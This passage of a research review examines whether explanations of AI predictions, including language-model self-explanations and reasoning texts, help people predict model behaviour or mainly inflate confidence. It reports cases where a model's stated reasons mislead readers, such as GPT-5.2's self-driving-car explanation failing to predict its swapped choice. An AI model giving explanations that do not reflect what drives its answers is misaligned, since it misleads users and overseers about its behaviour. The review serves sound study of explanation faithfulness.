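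Four of the seven charts explained a single case and three described the whole model. Adding text raised perceived understanding by 0.36 points for the single-case charts and 0.32 for the whole-model charts, and raised trust by 0.26 points for both. The difference in understanding was not significant (p = 0.80), but this doesn't show that text has the same effect on both kinds of chart. The reported figures imply a margin of error of almost 0.2 points, about half the size of the effect. Each chart also came from a different application, which could have hidden or created a difference.

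The ratings may be more revealing than the increases. Local charts received an average rating of 3.87 and global charts 3.67 (counting ratings with and without text), even though a chart of one case can't show how a model works in general.

Nearly all of that gap comes from one global chart, which plotted every case's SHAP value for every feature. It got the lowest rating of the seven, 3.32, while the other two global charts averaged about 3.85. People therefore felt they understood a model about as well from one case as from a simple global summary, but less well from the most detailed global chart. The detail may have made them more modest about their understanding, as it may have done with Chromik's box plots, or they may just have found the chart hard to read.

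### Persuasive reasons for a prediction

In Marusich and colleagues' own experiment, GPT-4o both made and explained the predictions. Half of the 320 participants judged whether people in the census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether students would pass a class. For each task, the researchers assigned 40 people to each of four conditions: the prediction alone, or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7, and then learned whether they had been right.

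The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), and an exploratory analysis suggests that they did so even when the predictions were wrong. Marusich and colleagues found that persuasive explanations had no substantial effect on the link between confidence and accuracy, which they had expected to weaken.

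This doesn't contradict the higher ratings in Truss and colleagues' study, because Marusich and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their own decisions. Someone may feel they understand GPT-4o's reasoning about a student and still be unsure whether the student will pass.

The feedback may also have limited people's confidence. In Chromik and colleagues' lending study, the crowd workers hardly changed their ratings until they saw their test results. Marusich and colleagues' participants got a result after every decision, so they had many chances to find out that a convincing explanation could be wrong. Truss and colleagues' participants never found out whether their understanding was correct.

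The calibration analysis could also have missed a general rise in confidence, because it tested whether people were right more often when they felt more confident. If an explanation had made everyone one point more confident in every decision, the relationship between confidence and accuracy would have stayed the same.

### Predicting a language model from one answer

Forward simulation is a more direct test, and in 2024 Chen and colleagues introduced a version for language models answering yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the first answer was right.

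*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to longer outputs from GPT-4 Turbo. Human annotators checked whether the points in an explanation of one output also appeared in outputs for similar inputs. For news summaries, 81–89% of the points carried over, depending on how the researchers asked for the explanation. For medical advice, only 51–59% did. A reader who generalized from the medical explanations would therefore often have been wrong, but the annotators didn't make predictions or rate their confidence.

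In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance. The results varied by type of follow-up question:

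| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes an assumption behind the question | 36% | 40% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |

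Many volunteers assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer to a follow-up question. This worked well when the two questions were almost the same, but volunteers did worse than random guessing when the follow-up changed an assumption. The explanation barely helped in those cases, often because it didn't mention the condition that had changed. Some explanations also led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

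This is the clearest sign that a language model's explanations of single answers make people overconfident. The rise in confidence can't have been limited to correct answers. Even if people had rated every correct answer 5, the wrong answers would still have averaged about 3.3, slightly more than the average for all answers before people saw any explanations.

But everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, and considering a question again can make people surer of their answer. A group that answered twice without explanations would have shown how much of the increase came from reconsidering. Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model is generous, since the gain was only two percentage points.

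### Reading a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users might expect this reasoning to be more informative than a short explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of the reasoning affect what comes next. They took solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written to school maths problems, and removed one earlier sentence at a time to see whether the model would then write a different next sentence. For each of 50 questions, 80 people chose which of four sentences had affected the next one.

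Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Those who expected to do well did no better than the rest (the correlation between expected and actual performance was −0.09). This suggests that they couldn't judge their own ability, though it doesn't show whether they were overconfident on average.

The test was also harder than it sounds. In one solution, the model wrote that each sprint was 60 metres long. An earlier sentence contained the same fact, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the original problem also gave the length. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Someone could get this question wrong and still understand how the model reached its answer. The results are a reason not to treat the text as a record of what caused what, but they don't show how well people would predict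 answers to new problems.

### Language models in place of human readers

Larger studies often use other language models instead of people to read the explanations, because models can make thousands of predictions cheaply. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five language models predict how 18 models, including some of the five, would answer slightly altered questions, mostly about people described in datasets. Seeing a model's explanation of its original answer raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. But in about 6–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong prediction.

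One such case was a dilemma about a self-driving car. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader of the first explanation would have had good reason to predict that it would let the car continue again.

However, language models may be poor substitutes for people in these tests. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for the volunteers. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since the language models could decline to guess and explanations may have made them do so less often. But on questions that both judged, a language model agreed with the volunteers only about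 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues' results therefore show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people would use it well or know when to doubt it.

### Summaries across many prompts

No study seems to have compared how accurately and confidently people predict a language model's outputs after seeing one explained answer versus a summary of its behaviour across many prompts.

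A small interview study, *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), comes close to testing whether aggregated explanations prevent overconfidence. Participants first saw highlighted words that a fake-review detector had used, then general language patterns that a language model had suggested to explain why such words were predictive. Eight participants began to reason about these patterns instead of single words, and people became more selective about when to rely on the detector. But they tended to accept the patterns that matched their own ideas about fake reviews. The detector may not use a pattern that sounds right to a reader, so this selectivity could leave people just as overconfident.

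Researchers can check such patterns by changing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that finds odd behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and samples the model's responses to each version. In one case, the model Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses when two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Other pairs of names had similar effects, which supports the explanation that the names misled the model.

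That explanation is based on hundreds of responses, but a reader who sees only the final sentence can't tell it apart from a guess based on a single response. They might also assume that Gemma misreads any code with such names, which the experiments didn't test. A table of the edits and their effects would show how much evidence there is and which cases it covers.

Karvonen and colleagues' data would work well for the missing comparison, because it includes the measured effect of each edit. One group could see Gemma's own explanation of a single response, and another could see the measured effects of several edits. Both groups would then predict the effects of further edits and rate their confidence in each prediction.
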